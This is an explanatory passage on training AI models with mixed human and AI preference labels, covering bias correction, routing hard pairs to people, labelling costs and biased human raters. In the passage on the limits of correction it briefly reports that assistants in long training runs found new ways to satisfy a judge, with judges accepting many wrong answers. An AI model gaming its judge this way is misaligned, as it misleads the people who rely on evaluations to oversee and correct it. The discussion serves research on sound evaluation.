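The researchers tested the method with judges they had deliberately biased, for example by making one favour longer summaries. Trusted labels made up 20% of the data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained assistant won against a fixed alternative.

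| Task | Trusted and AI labels mixed | AI labels corrected | Trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Summaries | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| Dialogue | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 |

The correction closed about 30% to 55% of the gap between mixed and trusted labels. With trusted labels for only 5% of the summaries, or about 740 prompts, it raised the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5%. A second method had less consistent results.

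None of the trusted labels in these experiments came directly from people. Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for the human raters on summaries and dialogue, and also judged the finished assistants. For the film reviews, a program that detects positive language both supplied the labels and judged the results. The gains were somewhat smaller when the judge was a GPT model not used in training (71.9% to 74.1% for summaries). The experiments therefore show that the method can pull an assistant towards a trusted source of labels, but they don't test whether it works with raters who get tired, misunderstand the instructions or disagree with one another.

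The correction also works only for the kinds of prompts and answers that people have labelled. The theory assumes that both sets of prompts come from the same source. Weighting can make a rare kind of answer count for more, but only if the human sample includes some. During long training runs, assistants have found new ways to satisfy a judge. A human sample from before training would contain no answers that use them, so the developer would have to collect more labels as the assistant changed.

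### Sending the hard cases to people

People could label the pairs that the AI judge handles badly, rather than a random sample. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) studies how to learn which pairs should go to people and which to an AI model. Lambert summarizes this paper and a related one as showing that results on broad evaluations are best when AI labels most pairs and people label the hard ones. Lambert contrasts this with earlier claims, based largely on chat tasks, that AI feedback could completely replace human data.

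A simple calculation shows why this can work. Suppose 80% of pairs are easy and 20% are hard. The AI judge is right on 95% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones. A human rater who gets bored with easy pairs is right on 90% of those and 75% of the hard ones.

| Who labels the pairs | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|
| Raters only | 87.0% |
| AI judge only | 88.0% |
| Raters label a random 20%, AI judge the rest | 87.8% |
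| Raters label the hard 20%, AI judge the rest | 91.0% |

Lambert estimates that a human label costs from $1 to $10 or more, and an AI label less than a cent. At $5 per human label, labelling 10,000 pairs would cost about $10,000 with the best option in the table, compared with $50,000 with human raters alone.

Hard pairs are difficult to identify. A developer could look for pairs where the judge's verdict changes when the answers are swapped, or where several judges disagree. But these signals miss mistakes that judges make consistently. In Zhou's experiment with mathematics answers, three judges unanimously accepted 55% of the trained assistant's wrong answers. A system that sent people only disputed answers would have sent them none of these. Developers should therefore also send people some pairs on which the judges agree. If developers record each pair's chance of selection, they can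 use the human labels to estimate and correct the judge's bias.

Pairs that are hard for an AI judge may be just as hard for people. Some are close calls or matters of taste, which one more human label won't settle. Others require more time or knowledge than a typical rater has. The choice of labeller should depend on whether a particular person would judge the pair better than the AI, which probably varies by subject. Lambert notes that no study has established the best balance of human and AI labels across all domains, partly because academics struggle to collect high-quality human data. The leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

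### When the human labels are biased too

Statistical correction and routing both treat human labels as more accurate than AI labels. If raters share a bias that the AI judge lacks, these methods will bring it back into the results. Suppose two assistants are equally good but one writes longer answers. An AI judge with no length bias would put the win rate of the assistant with longer answers at 50%, while raters who slightly favour length would put it at 55%. Statistical correction would treat the 5-point difference as the judge's error and move the estimate to 55%.

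Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to poorly instructed crowdworkers as much as to AI judges. If the majority of crowdworkers don't consistently agree with the labels a developer wants, their judgements also need correcting against a better source of truth.

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study how to divide a budget between true labels and cheaper comparisons. In one of their examples, two AI models estimate how risky a social media post is. A moderator can quickly pick the more plausible estimate or pay for a full investigation. The researchers prove that without some full investigations, the final estimate won't converge on the right value. Whether the quick comparisons are also worth buying depends on how much information they add for their price.

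Even this method assumes that the moderator always picks the estimate closer to the truth. A moderator who tends to believe the more confident estimate would break that assumption. In their test with real data, the researchers calculated the comparisons from human scores instead of asking people to make them.

For questions with a correct answer, developers would often do better to buy fewer, more careful human labels. A budget of $50,000 could pay for 10,000 labels at $5 each or 1,000 at $50 each. The larger sample has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the smaller one. But if hurried raters share a bias of 5 points and careful ones don't, the smaller sample will usually be closer to the truth. The extra $45 per label could pay specialists to check sources, run code or work through a calculation.

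Developers can't find the correct tone for an assistant by taking extra care, because people want different things. A correction sample from English-speaking contractors in the United States will pull the AI judge towards their taste, even when the assistant is talking to someone in Nairobi or Seoul. Before collecting the sample, the developer has to decide whose preferences it should represent.
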